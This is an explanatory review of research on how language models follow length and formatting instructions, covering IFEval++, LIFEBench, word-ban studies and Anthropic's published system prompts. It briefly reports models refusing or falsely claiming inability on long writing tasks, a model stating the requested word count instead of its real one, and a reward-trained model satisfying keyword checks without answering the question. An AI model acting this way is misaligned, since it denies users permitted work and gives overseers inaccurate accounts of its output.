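### IFEval++ and small changes of wording

A benchmark usually tests each request in one form, while users phrase the same request in many ways. In December 2025 Dong and colleagues released IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. A language model wrote the variants using three methods. One IFEval prompt, for example, requests a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words:

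- Three variants reword the prompt and leave the requirement alone.
- Three change the requirement or the task slightly, for example to "around 450 words".
- Three add a compatible extra request, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original constraint.

Automatically written prompts can contain contradictions, so the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the scoring program's code and had it screen them. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it caught all but three. It also flagged some of IFEval's original prompts, and many of these were flawed or ambiguous. The researchers corrected them before testing any models.

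*Reliable@10* is the share of the 541 cases in which a model passes all ten prompts. GPT-5 had the highest reliable@10 score of the 46 models, at 78.4%, down from 95.9% on the original prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%, and the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%.

These drops can occur even if rewording doesn't lower a model's average compliance, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even when all ten are equally easy. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score was higher because its failures tended to cluster in the same cases. A model that failed 2.4% of prompts at random would also score about 78%. So reliable@10 measures consistency, which matters to someone who makes similar requests all day and notices each failure.

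Dong and colleagues also scored each method separately, counting a case as a pass only if the model passed the original prompt and all three variants from that method. GPT-5 passed 90.4% of cases with rewording, 88.7% with changed requirements or tasks, and 86.5% with an extra request. Adding another request may therefore weaken compliance with the first, though the differences are small.

A pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B found that even the number in a length request can affect whether the model complies. The researchers turned 48 prompts into templates and varied the word count from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, preceded by "at least", "at most" or "around". Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures, although the new limit is easier to meet. An assistant that meets a limit once may therefore miss a nearly identical one later for reasons unrelated to conversation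 length.

### Comparing compliance with the default

A high compliance rate does not necessarily mean that the request had any effect. Suppose 90% of replies satisfy a constraint when the user asks for it, but 85% would have satisfied it anyway. Out of every 100 replies, 15 would have broken the constraint by default, and 10 still break it. If the request never turns a compliant reply into a failure, the default won in two-thirds of the cases where the request should have changed something. Under that assumption, the rate of reversion in those cases is:

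$$\text{reversion rate} = \frac{1 - \text{compliance with the request}}{1 - \text{compliance without the request}}$$

A second constraint might be satisfied by 5% of replies by default and 70% on request. Its compliance rate is 20 points lower than the first constraint's, but the model reverted in only 30 of the 95 cases where the request mattered, or 32%. Comparing only the compliance rates would suggest that the model was better at following the first request, even though that request had far less effect.

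Neither IFEval nor IFBench reports how often models meet a constraint when the prompt leaves it out, and for some IFEval prompts that baseline matters a lot. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the place and year, in fewer than 487 words. The sample reply takes about a dozen words, and few models would come near the limit even if the prompt didn't mention it. Minimum lengths have a similar problem. A model that writes 600 words by default will satisfy "at least 400 words" through the same habit that makes it break "under 80 words". An average over both kinds of limit can therefore rise even if the model gets no better at being brief.

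SEQUOR, the benchmark built from requests in real chats, drops constraints that replies already satisfy without being asked. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) goes further by testing only instructions that conflict with the conventions models learn in training, and reports finding no earlier benchmark with this focus. A simpler remedy would be to run every prompt with and without the constraint and publish both compliance rates. This would take little extra work for bans on bullets or headings, since the same program can check both sets of replies.

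### Programs and LLM judges

A program gives the same result for the same reply every time, and it isn't biased toward long or well-formatted answers. But it checks only what its author thought to check, so it can miss a list without bullet marks, such as the one in the Lisbon example.

A reply can pass without answering the question. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with a reward for each constraint that a program found satisfied. They asked one of these models how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords, at least six highlighted passages and at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never addressed the shop's prices. They also had GPT-4.1 rate how well replies answered the prompts with the constraints removed. It scored the trained model's replies lower than those from the model before this training, although the trained model satisfied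 more constraints.

An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a reply meets a requirement, can consider meaning. A competent judge should recognize that the Lisbon reply is not continuous prose. Judges can also assess tone, audience or whether a summary is too detailed, which a short program cannot do. But they make their own mistakes. In earlier experiments, GPT-4 preferred long answers, bold type and lists when it compared replies. A yes-or-no question about a single requirement leaves less room for such preferences, although the judge can still misread the reply or apply a standard the user would not share.

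The choice of judge also affects the score. For *COMPLEXIF*, a benchmark of requests that combine several constraints, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B judge identical replies. Changing the judge moved a model's score by five to nine points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. *COMPLEXIF* recommends using programs to check format constraints and judges to check the rest, and paying more attention to rankings than to absolute scores. Rankings are enough for choosing between models, but they are less useful for estimating how often an assistant ignores a request, where an error of nine points could be larger than the effect being measured.

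Checking a request for plain prose takes both methods, because the request is partly about marks on the page and partly about how the text reads. *VerIF* offers some evidence that the methods complement each other. It used both kinds of check as the reward for training a model, which then scored 84.5% on IFEval. Two versions without the programs scored 76.2% and 81.7%, and a version without the LLM judge scored 74.7%, so the judge improved results even on a benchmark that programs score. For the Lisbon reply, a program would count the 83 words and look for bullet marks and hash signs, and a judge would decide whether the labelled lines amount to a list. People would still need to label a sample of borderline replies to find out whether the judge's decisions match those of users.

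## Requests about length

Users can ask for a short answer in several ways. "Be brief" leaves the length to the model. "Under 80 words" sets a maximum. "Exactly 80 words" sets a target, which a reply can miss by being too long or too short. "Answer in one sentence" limits the structure of the reply and only indirectly its length.

A program can detect that a 90-word reply breaks a request for "exactly 80 words" or "under 80 words." The same reply breaks "be brief" only if the user wanted something shorter, and it meets a one-sentence limit if all 90 words are in one sentence. To write exactly 80 words, the model must stop at the eightieth, but a rough sense of length is enough to stay under 80.

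### Why counting is hard

A language model has no running total of the words it has written. Each time it picks a token, it has to estimate how much it has written from the text in its context, using the fixed amount of computation available for a single token. Because a word may take several tokens, even a good sense of position in the text gives only a rough word count. To end the answer sensibly at the right length, the model also has to estimate in advance how many words the remaining points will need.

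In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) gave 11 models sentences of one to ten words and asked how many tokens each sentence contained. The models were right at least 95% of the time for one or two words, but average accuracy fell below 20% for ten. The wording of the question probably made the models look worse at counting than they were. The researchers used "tokens" to mean words, but the term can also mean the chunks of text a model reads, and they would have marked a correct count of those chunks as wrong. The models also weren't told to count step by step.

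Models misjudge the length of their own writing too. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models to add a word count to the end of each reply. Models tended to write too much and report too low a count when the limit was short, and to write too little and report too high a count when it was long. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the number in the request even when its reply was a different length. Users therefore can't rely on a model's statement that it has kept to a limit.

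Reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply, can partly overcome this problem. In a case study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode, the model drafted an answer, counted its words and revised it if the count was wrong. This helped somewhat with a 16-word target but failed with long targets.

### Writing with a visible count

If the difficulty is keeping count, writing the count into the reply should help. In August 2025 Xie and Lee tested a prompt that makes the model put a number before every word, counting down to zero. For a five-word answer, the output looks like this:

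```
<5>Visit <4>the <3>Oceanarium <2>before <1>lunch. <0>
```

The model reads the last number, subtracts one, writes another word, and stops at zero, so it no longer has to track how many words it has written. A program then removes the numbers.

Xie and Lee compared this with a plain request for the same number of words, counting a reply as compliant only if it had exactly that number. They report in their abstract that GPT-4.1's compliance rose from below 30% to above 95% on MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied questions with target lengths. Their main table instead gives a rise from 9.7% to 74.9%, while a passage of the text gives 96.3% as the final figure, but the improvement is large whichever figures are right. On a simpler task, writing a passage on any topic with a target between 1 and 1,000 words, GPT-4.1's compliance rose from 1.9% to 94.2%.

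This suggests that models miss exact targets mainly because they lose count, since GPT-4.1 could produce a reply of the right length when it had a countdown to follow. But the countdown prompt also contained detailed rules, a worked example and a list of typical errors, while the plain request was a single sentence, so some of the gain may have come from the extra emphasis. A long prompt with the same warnings but no countdown would have shown how much.

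Requiring an exact match is also a strict test. With the plain request, GPT-4.1 matched the target length exactly on fewer than one in ten MT-Bench-LI questions, but it missed by about ten words on average, or 6% of the target. Few users would notice an error that small or consider it a return to the default length.

With the countdown, an LLM judge's average score for GPT-4.1's answers fell from 4.84 to 4.06, perhaps because numbering every word limits how the model can shape a sentence. When the model wrote a free draft first and then rewrote it with the countdown, the score rose to 5.33 and exact compliance was 66.9%. The reasoning model o4-mini came close to the target without the countdown. Given a plain request on the simpler task, it hit the target 41.6% of the time, and its average error was only 4%. With the countdown it hit the target slightly more often, but its average error rose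 to 48% because it sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers.

### Targets from 16 to 8,192 words

*LIFEBench* covers a much wider range of lengths than most users ask for. Its 360 basic tasks, in English and Chinese, involve answering questions, summarising documents, reasoning through problems and creative writing. The researchers made 10,800 items by combining each task with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters in Chinese), and three forms of request, "equal to", "at most" and "at least".

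The benchmark has two measures. *Length Deviation* (LD) is the size of the miss as a share of the target:

$$\text{LD} = \frac{\text{length of reply} - \text{target length}}{\text{target length}}$$

Averages of this number can mislead, because a reply that is 50% too long cancels out one that is 50% too short. *Length Score* (LS) avoids this by converting every miss into a mark between 0 and 100. For exact targets the formula is:

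$$\text{LS} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5 \times \text{LD}} & \text{if the reply is too short} \\ 100\,e^{-2 \times \text{LD}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a user asks for exactly 80 words and gets 100. The deviation is (100 − 80) / 80 = 0.25, and the score is 100 × e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 61. A 60-word reply is also off by 20 words, but its score is 100 × e<sup>−1.25</sup>, or about 29. The researchers penalized short replies more because a user can delete extra words more easily than supply missing ones. But someone who asked for 80 words in order to read less might well prefer the 60-word reply.

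The table gives average scores across all ten lengths for six of the 26 models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Exact target | Ceiling | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.7 | 93.8 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

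*Average Length Score by type of request, from LIFEBench.*

Models were far better at staying under a word limit than at hitting an exact word count, and 19 of the 26 scored above 90 on limits. But the average overstates how well they keep to short limits, because four of the ten limits were 1,024 words or higher, and many replies would have stayed under those without any instruction.

Scores for exact targets depended heavily on the length requested. For targets up to 128 words, o3-mini scored above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70, though eight models scored below 60. As the target rose from 256 to 2,048 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 81 to 37. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40.

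When models missed long length targets, their replies were usually too short. Some models stopped early, and others declined the task or claimed they couldn't write that much. The researchers call these "lazy strategies", and they appeared in more than 10% of replies on average when the requested length was 8,192 words. Refusals also occurred in a base model, so later training cannot be their only source. Nine of the 26 models had no chance of reaching 8,192 words, because they could write at most 8,192 tokens in a reply and English text normally takes more than one token per word.

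A model that writes 2,000 words when asked for 8,000 has poor length control but isn't verbose, so the two problems are separate, although the model's default length may contribute to both. Models overshot short targets and undershot long ones, as expected if their replies tended towards their usual length. Miscounting could produce the same pattern, and *LIFEBench* doesn't separate the two explanations.

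The length of the source text also mattered. Summaries had the lowest scores for 19 of the 26 models. To check whether long source texts were the cause, the researchers cut the same documents to different lengths and asked for a continuation of each. For 21 models, control of length got markedly worse as the source text grew, by up to 13.6 points. A 100-word limit is thus harder for a model to meet when it summarizes a long report than when it answers a short question.

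### Ceilings and ranges in newer models

Two studies from 2026 provide better evidence on short limits, although neither was mainly about length. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) studied which arguments models keep when space is limited. They asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and told them to write "no more than" 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words. A sixth version of the prompt had no limit. Each model answered each version five times.

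| Model | No limit | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 441 | 48 | 96 | 190 | 732 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 49 | 94 | 190 | 881 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 393 | 42 | 88 | 146 | 612 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 317 | 41 | 83 | 143 | 442 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 45 | 92 | 185 | 504 |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 36 | 63 | 107 | 280 |

*Average words per answer under each ceiling, from Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan.*

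The average answer was under the word limit in every case, and usually close to it at the shorter limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was wordier than GPT-5 on YapBench, cut its average answer from 422 words to 49 when the limit was 50. A wordy default evidently doesn't prevent a model from following a clear numerical limit. However, these averages don't show how often answers stayed within the limit. If answers average 49 words under a 50-word limit, many could still run a few words over.

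The 1,000-word limit instead made all eight models write more, 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as with no limit. Someone who adds "no more than 1,000 words" to keep an answer short may therefore get one twice as long. The models seem to have treated the limit partly as a sign of the length wanted. This is reasonable, because every version of the prompt called the answer an "essay", and a teacher who sets an essay of up to 1,000 words doesn't expect 300. The effect might be smaller in a different context.

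Grok 4's answers averaged 181 words with no limit and 107 words with a 200-word ceiling. Evidently, a word limit or target can lengthen or shorten a reply even when the default length already satisfies the request.

A length range sets a minimum as well as a maximum. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model comments on 1,227 photographs that people had posted online for criticism. The human comments averaged 54 words. Without a length limit, seven models averaged 240 to 397 words, depending on the model and the prompt.

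When the researchers asked for 50–150 words, the models' average comment length fell to between 101 and 151 words. Three of the strongest models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, stayed within the range every time, but their comments were still about twice as long as the human ones. About 80% of comments from the nine models tested with this range were within it, and the rest were too long. When asked for 30–60 words, five of seven models averaged between 48 and 59, close to the human length. The worst, LLaVA-1.6, averaged 118, and would have averaged more if a technical limit on output had not cut off many of its comments.

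Ghiasvand and colleagues conclude that the models could write at human length but were poorly calibrated, misjudging how much to write unless the request was tight. The results support this for the stronger models. When asked for 50–150 words, these models wrote 116, which was within the range but more than a person would write, even though 54 words would also have been acceptable.

The same study suggests that LLM judges still reward this habit. Four judges compared the models' comments with human ones and chose the more useful. Every judge chose the models' comments less often, by 6 to 19 percentage points, when the models were limited to 30–60 words than when they had the looser range.

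### Vague words and structural limits

Users often have a length in mind that they never put in the prompt. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a similar gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash made small changes to the wording of 100 how-to questions, such as how to cook an omelette, each adding, removing or replacing one idea. The aim was to make another model keep to a word limit. A program counted an answer as a success if it had fewer than 50 words, but Gemini was not given that number. Gemini then summarised which kinds of edit had worked and which had not.

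According to the summary for o4-mini, words such as "brief" and "high-level" did not reliably change the length of an answer. Neither did asking for a different format, such as bullet points, or setting a limit close to the model's usual length. Successful edits set a number far from the usual length or used an extreme phrase such as "one-word answer". Removing unnecessary parts of the question sometimes changed the length too.

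The hidden 50-word test makes these findings harder to interpret. If "be brief" cut an answer from 300 words to 70, the program still recorded a failure. The summary for GPT-5 lists a 100-word maximum among the edits that did not work, but a 95-word answer would have obeyed it. A request for four sentences is also on GPT-5's list of failures, yet four ordinary sentences can easily exceed 50 words. The successes include a one-paragraph limit for GPT-5 and a one-sentence limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

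So the study provides little evidence on whether models follow structural limits, but it does show how loosely such limits control length. A model can stop at the end of a sentence or paragraph without keeping a running word count, so "one sentence" is probably easier to follow than "exactly 20 words." But the model may pack several points into one long sentence, which meets the request and still leaves the user with too much to read.

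The lists are also a language model's account of patterns in the data, not measurements of each phrase's effect. They are sometimes inconsistent, with character limits described as unreliable for GPT-5 but effective for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, the advice as a whole was useful. When Gemini followed it to edit 100 new questions, making up to four changes to each, the success rate rose from 34% to 68% for o4-mini and from 33% to 86% for GPT-5. Much of the gain may have come from the simplest advice on the lists, which is to state a low number.

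### Inability, ambiguity and habit

The size of a miss helps to show its cause. Given a plain length request, GPT-4.1 missed by an average of 6% on varied questions and 24% in open-ended writing. For an 80-word target, those errors would be about 5 and 19 words. A 300-word reply is 220 words too long, which would be an extraordinary miscount. A model also doesn't need to count accurately to stay under a limit. If it is often off by 10%, it can aim for 70 words and stay under 80 nearly every time. The averages in the study of contested questions suggest that models do leave some margin.

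Inability is therefore a good explanation for why assistants narrowly miss exact length targets, and for much of their failure to write several thousand words, but it doesn't explain well why they write several times more than a short word limit allows.

Many disappointing responses to "be brief" or to a generous length limit result from ambiguity in the request. A 150-word answer is brief compared with a 400-word default but long compared with the two sentences the user wanted, and the request does not specify which comparison applies. When the wording leaves the length open, the model seems to lean towards the length that training has made usual, so the effects of ambiguity and habit are hard to separate.

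The clearest sign that a model is returning to its default length is a reply that far exceeds a low, explicit limit. In these studies, that happened mainly with small or older models, such as LLaVA-1.6, which wrote 118 words when asked for 30–60. The strongest models usually stayed close to such limits when the limit was the only demand on length and came in the same message as the question. When a user asks for fewer than 80 words and still gets 300, the cause is probably something these tests left out, such as a conflicting instruction, a task that seems to call for more detail, or a limit set several turns earlier.

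## Requests to leave formatting out

To follow a request for "no bullet points", a model only has to leave something out, which takes no counting, and any current assistant can write a plain paragraph. Misunderstanding is seldom a good explanation for failure either. The ChatGPT reply that apologised for using bold and then used more of it suggests that the model had understood the request.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why models use formatting they were told to leave out. One is *priming*, in which mentioning a thing makes it more likely to appear. A user can hardly ban bullets without writing "bullets", and the word then becomes part of the context from which the model picks each token. Psychologists have described a similar effect in people, who end up thinking of a white bear when they try not to. The other explanation is that training pushes the model towards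 bullets more strongly than the ban pushes it away from them.

If priming is the main cause, a model should use a type of formatting more often when told to leave it out than when the prompt never mentions it. If habit is the main cause, the instruction should make that formatting less likely, but should fail most often where the model's default is strongest.

### Single banned words

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested both explanations on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. The paper's first version, from January 2026, contained measurement and analysis errors. Rana corrected them and reran every experiment, and the figures below are from the revision.

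Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" or "Spill the ___". To check that the answer was obvious, Rana had another language model answer each prompt without seeing the intended word, and kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word. Qwen then had to answer each prompt in exactly one word, with and without an instruction not to use the obvious one. With the instruction, Qwen answered each prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 answers.

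Rana measured the strength of the habit as *P*<sub>0</sub>, the probability that the answer would begin with the banned word if there were no ban. The likelier the word, the more often Qwen used it anyway:

| Probability without the ban (*P*<sub>0</sub>) | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
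| 0.8 or above | 903 | 43.9% |

*Violations by strength of habit, from Rana.*

A curve fitted to all 40,000 answers gives the chance *p* of a violation:

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For a word with a *P*<sub>0</sub> of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and *p* is about 6%. For a *P*<sub>0</sub> of 0.9, the sum is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, and *p* is about 39%. The curve describes averages, but prompts with a similar *P*<sub>0</sub> often had very different violation rates.

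These rates fit the habit explanation, but they don't mean that a ban has less effect on a strong habit. Without the ban, Qwen would use a word with a *P*<sub>0</sub> of 0.9 about nine times in ten, so a 39% violation rate means the ban prevented more than half of those uses.

Rana also recorded the answer Qwen gave when it always took the most likely token, and counted a prompt as a failure if that answer contained the banned word. In 27% of the 624 failures, the ban had raised the word's probability, as priming predicts, but it also did so in 13% of the successes. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out. In the remaining 33%, it made little difference. Most failures therefore came from a ban that was too weak rather than one that backfired.

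When Qwen was unlikely to use a word, a failed ban usually made the word more likely. In the lowest band, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures and lowered it by an average of 0.02 in the 942 successes. These effects roughly cancel out, so banning an unlikely word did almost nothing on average, but it occasionally put the word into the answer.

Priming could still be more common than 27% suggests, because Rana measured only the net effect of the whole instruction. Naming a word might raise its probability while "do not" lowers it by more. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It compared how easily a concept could be detected in a model's internal state when the prompt mentioned it, banned it or left it out. A banned concept was harder to detect than one the prompt simply mentioned,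 but much easier to detect than one the prompt left out. So a ban seems to leave the concept active, though a concept detected inside a model won't necessarily appear in its output.

Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, give priming a larger role. They placed distracting text after a ban and measured how strongly the banned concept came back. It rebounded immediately after the ban, and more strongly when the distracting text was longer or had meaningful content. Repetition, however, helped the model suppress the concept. This is hard to reconcile with a simple priming explanation, in which every further mention should strengthen the rebound.

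### Where the ban loses

Qwen2.5-7B processes text through 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer updates an internal state, and the model uses the final state to pick its next token. Rana used a technique called the *logit lens* to estimate which token the model would pick if it stopped after each layer.

Up to layer 21, Qwen gave the banned word almost no probability, whether or not it later used the word. Failures and successes diverged only in the last six layers. For the words Qwen was most inclined to use, the final probability without a ban was 0.94 on prompts where the ban would fail and 0.93 on those where it would succeed. Adding the ban lowered it to 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes.

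In each layer, *attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, including the ban, and a *feed-forward network* then processes the result. In the last layer, the feed-forward network raised the banned word's score by 12.4 points in failures and 9.7 in successes. (These are raw scores, which the model converts into probabilities.) Attention lowered the score by only 0.8 points in failures and 1.2 in successes. Most of the difference between failures and successes therefore came from the feed-forward network.

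To test whether these layers caused the outcome, Rana copied the internal state from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time. In successes, doing this at the last layer raised the banned word's probability by 0.38, so the late layers had been carrying the ban's effect. In failures, the same change lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had been promoting the word. But Rana drew the 250 prompts for this test evenly from the five bands of *P*<sub>0</sub>, while 70% of all failures were in the top band, so the test overrepresented failures with unlikely words, where priming is typical.

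Another apparent sign of priming did not distinguish failures from successes. The model attended more to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The January version had not checked how often its signs of failure also appeared in successes.

### Word bans that work

Rana tested only one small model and bans on single words, so applying the results to bullets is an inference. The task was also unusually hard to complete without breaking the ban. "What is the capital of France?" has no good one-word answer except "Paris", so Qwen had to give either a wrong answer or a forbidden one. A model told not to use bullets can still answer well in paragraphs.

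The game of Taboo is closer to that situation, because a player must describe a target word without using certain related words but can choose among many descriptions. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 194 Italian Taboo cards and asked for descriptions of up to 30 words. They also counted other forms of a forbidden word as violations.

Gemma 3 4B kept to the rules on 34.0% of the cards when the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words and on 91.2% when it listed them. The larger gpt-oss-20b went from 24.7% to 72.2% with reasoning off. It reached 97.4% with reasoning on, and its only remaining violations were related forms of the forbidden words. Reasoning may help because the model can check possible wordings before choosing one.

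Listing the forbidden words greatly raised compliance in both models, whereas it should have lowered compliance if priming usually outweighed the ban. Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the forbidden concepts without naming them, by adjusting Gemma's internal state as it wrote. Compliance was only about 56%, far below the result of listing the words.

The descriptions Gemma wrote under the ban weren't especially good. When it had to guess the target word from them, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses 11.3% of the time. This rose to 17.0% when a program blocked the forbidden words during writing instead. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model told to avoid certain words becomes overly cautious and says too little.

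Models' defaults still affect compliance when good alternatives exist. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed coding instructions more than 99% of the time when the instructions matched how they would normally write the code. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower when the instructions conflicted with those defaults, regardless of how the researchers worded them. The study suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but it did not directly test rewording instructions this way.

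### Bans on bullets and Markdown

The clearest evidence on bullets comes from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' study of small bans, whose main finding was how much content the bans removed from answers. When told not to use bullets, numbered lists or dashes, both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B complied in all 120 answers. This is the same Qwen model that used banned words in 44% of its answers when it was most inclined to use them.

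Llama did much worse with a ban on colons, which it obeyed in only 65.8% of answers, because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:". Yet when the researchers banned both commas and colons, it complied 98.3% of the time. Banning commas probably made Llama write a short piece of prose instead of its usual structured answer, so there were no headings to put colons in. A ban on one detail can apparently fail because the model is still following the larger pattern that includes it.

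*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) tested twelve newer and larger models from five companies. The models wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, usually ten each, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid Markdown, headers, bullets, bold and lists. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's formatting from 6.27 features per 1,000 words to none, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 6.15 to none. Only Claude Haiku 3.5 still used any formatting when told not to, and its rate fell from 5.36 features per 1,000 words to 0.9.

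Some of those zeros are weak evidence that the models obeyed the ban, because GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B used no formatting even without it, since an essay already calls for prose. A question about what to pack for a trip would be a harder test. Both studies also asked for prose along with banning formatting, so they can't show whether "no bullet points" would work as well alone. Both also relied on programs that look for formatting marks in the text.

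Even so, these results make it unlikely that naming bullets in a request to avoid them generally backfires. They also suggest that assistants, despite a strong tendency to use bullets when nobody objects, usually leave them out when explicitly asked to in the same message as the question.

### The em dash

Em dashes have proved more stubborn. ChatGPT became known for overusing them, and many readers take them as a sign of machine-written text. Freeburg tested four models under an additional condition that banned them by name:

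| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Ban on Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Ban on Markdown and em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

*Em dashes per 1,000 words, from Freeburg.*

After an explicit ban on em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used about 3.8 per 1,000 words, more than the average of 3.23 in the eight published human-written essays that Freeburg used for comparison. In 5,000-word essays, it used nearly seven per 1,000 words despite the ban.

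Habit and priming predict opposite results here, and the evidence fits habit better. Unlike the general ban on Markdown, the stricter ban mentioned em dashes. If mentioning them had mainly primed the models to use them, the stricter ban should have produced more em dashes. It produced fewer in all four models, though GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 still used some.

It is less clear why em dashes outlast other formatting habits. Freeburg argues that they are a remnant of Markdown, in which dashes mark the boundaries between parts of a text. Because an em dash is also ordinary punctuation, a ban on Markdown might miss it, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 used em dashes after a ban that named them. Perhaps a model has many more chances to slip with em dashes, because it chooses once per answer whether to write a list but could use an em dash in almost any sentence. That can't be the whole explanation,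 because commas offer just as many chances and Llama avoided them in 99.2% of answers. The differences between models suggest that each company's training matters more than the mark itself.

Engadget reported that ChatGPT used to ignore custom instructions against em dashes. On 12 November 2025, OpenAI released *GPT‑5.1* and described the version for everyday use as better at following instructions. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the company had also improved how custom instructions work. Within two days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when custom instructions ban em dashes, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025).

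The company more modestly described ChatGPT as "better" at avoiding em dashes when told to in custom instructions, as quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*. Neither statement included a compliance rate, and ChatGPT would still use em dashes by default.

Freeburg's results from early 2026 show a large improvement between OpenAI models, with GPT-5.4 complying fully with a ban on em dashes. But even without the ban, GPT-5.4 used fewer than one em dash per 1,000 words, compared with more than eleven for GPT-4.1, so its full compliance may be due as much to a weaker habit as to better instruction-following. Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence that a model can drop a strong habit on request, because it went from more than eight em dashes per 1,000 words to none.

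### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Developers also tell models to limit formatting. In the core system prompts it published for Claude's website and apps in autumn 2025, Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 not to use bullets or numbered lists in reports, documents or explanations unless the user asked for a list.

The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), had a similar rule and also covered style requests. If a user explicitly asked for minimal formatting, or for no bullets, headers, lists or bold, Claude "should always format its responses without these things as requested". The prompt for Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June and reproduced in English on Anthropic's Russian page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), did not contain this sentence. It told Claude to write reports and explanations in prose without bullets unless the person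 asked for a list or ranking. But it also permitted lists where the content was complex enough to make them "essential for clarity", and it gave no instruction for cases where the user had banned them.

Anthropic changed both parts in the Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September. The prompt, again given in English on a German page, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), allows lists where they "help with clarity", a lower bar than "essential". Anthropic removed the general rule against bullets in reports and explanations and restored the sentence about explicit requests word for word. Claude should also leave out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, because it can make them feel formal.

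Claude may therefore use lists more readily by default, but it is also told more clearly to leave them out when users ask. The prompts show what Anthropic wanted, but not how often Claude complied. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, also points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the further instructions Claude receives for particular tools and features. Some of those instructions could affect formatting.

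### Lists disguised as paragraphs

A model can avoid bullets as instructed and still write a list. In the Lisbon conversation, it might answer, "Start at the Oceanarium. Have lunch at Time Out Market. Hear fado in Alfama. Book ahead." Each sentence is still a separate list item, but a program that searches for formatting marks would not detect the list.

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 terrible writers that pack short, curt points into dense paragraphs, in effect writing bulleted lists without the bullets. Breunig partly blames a system prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. Breunig worked from an unofficial copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt, but the passages on lists that the post quotes from both versions of the prompt match Anthropic's own pages.

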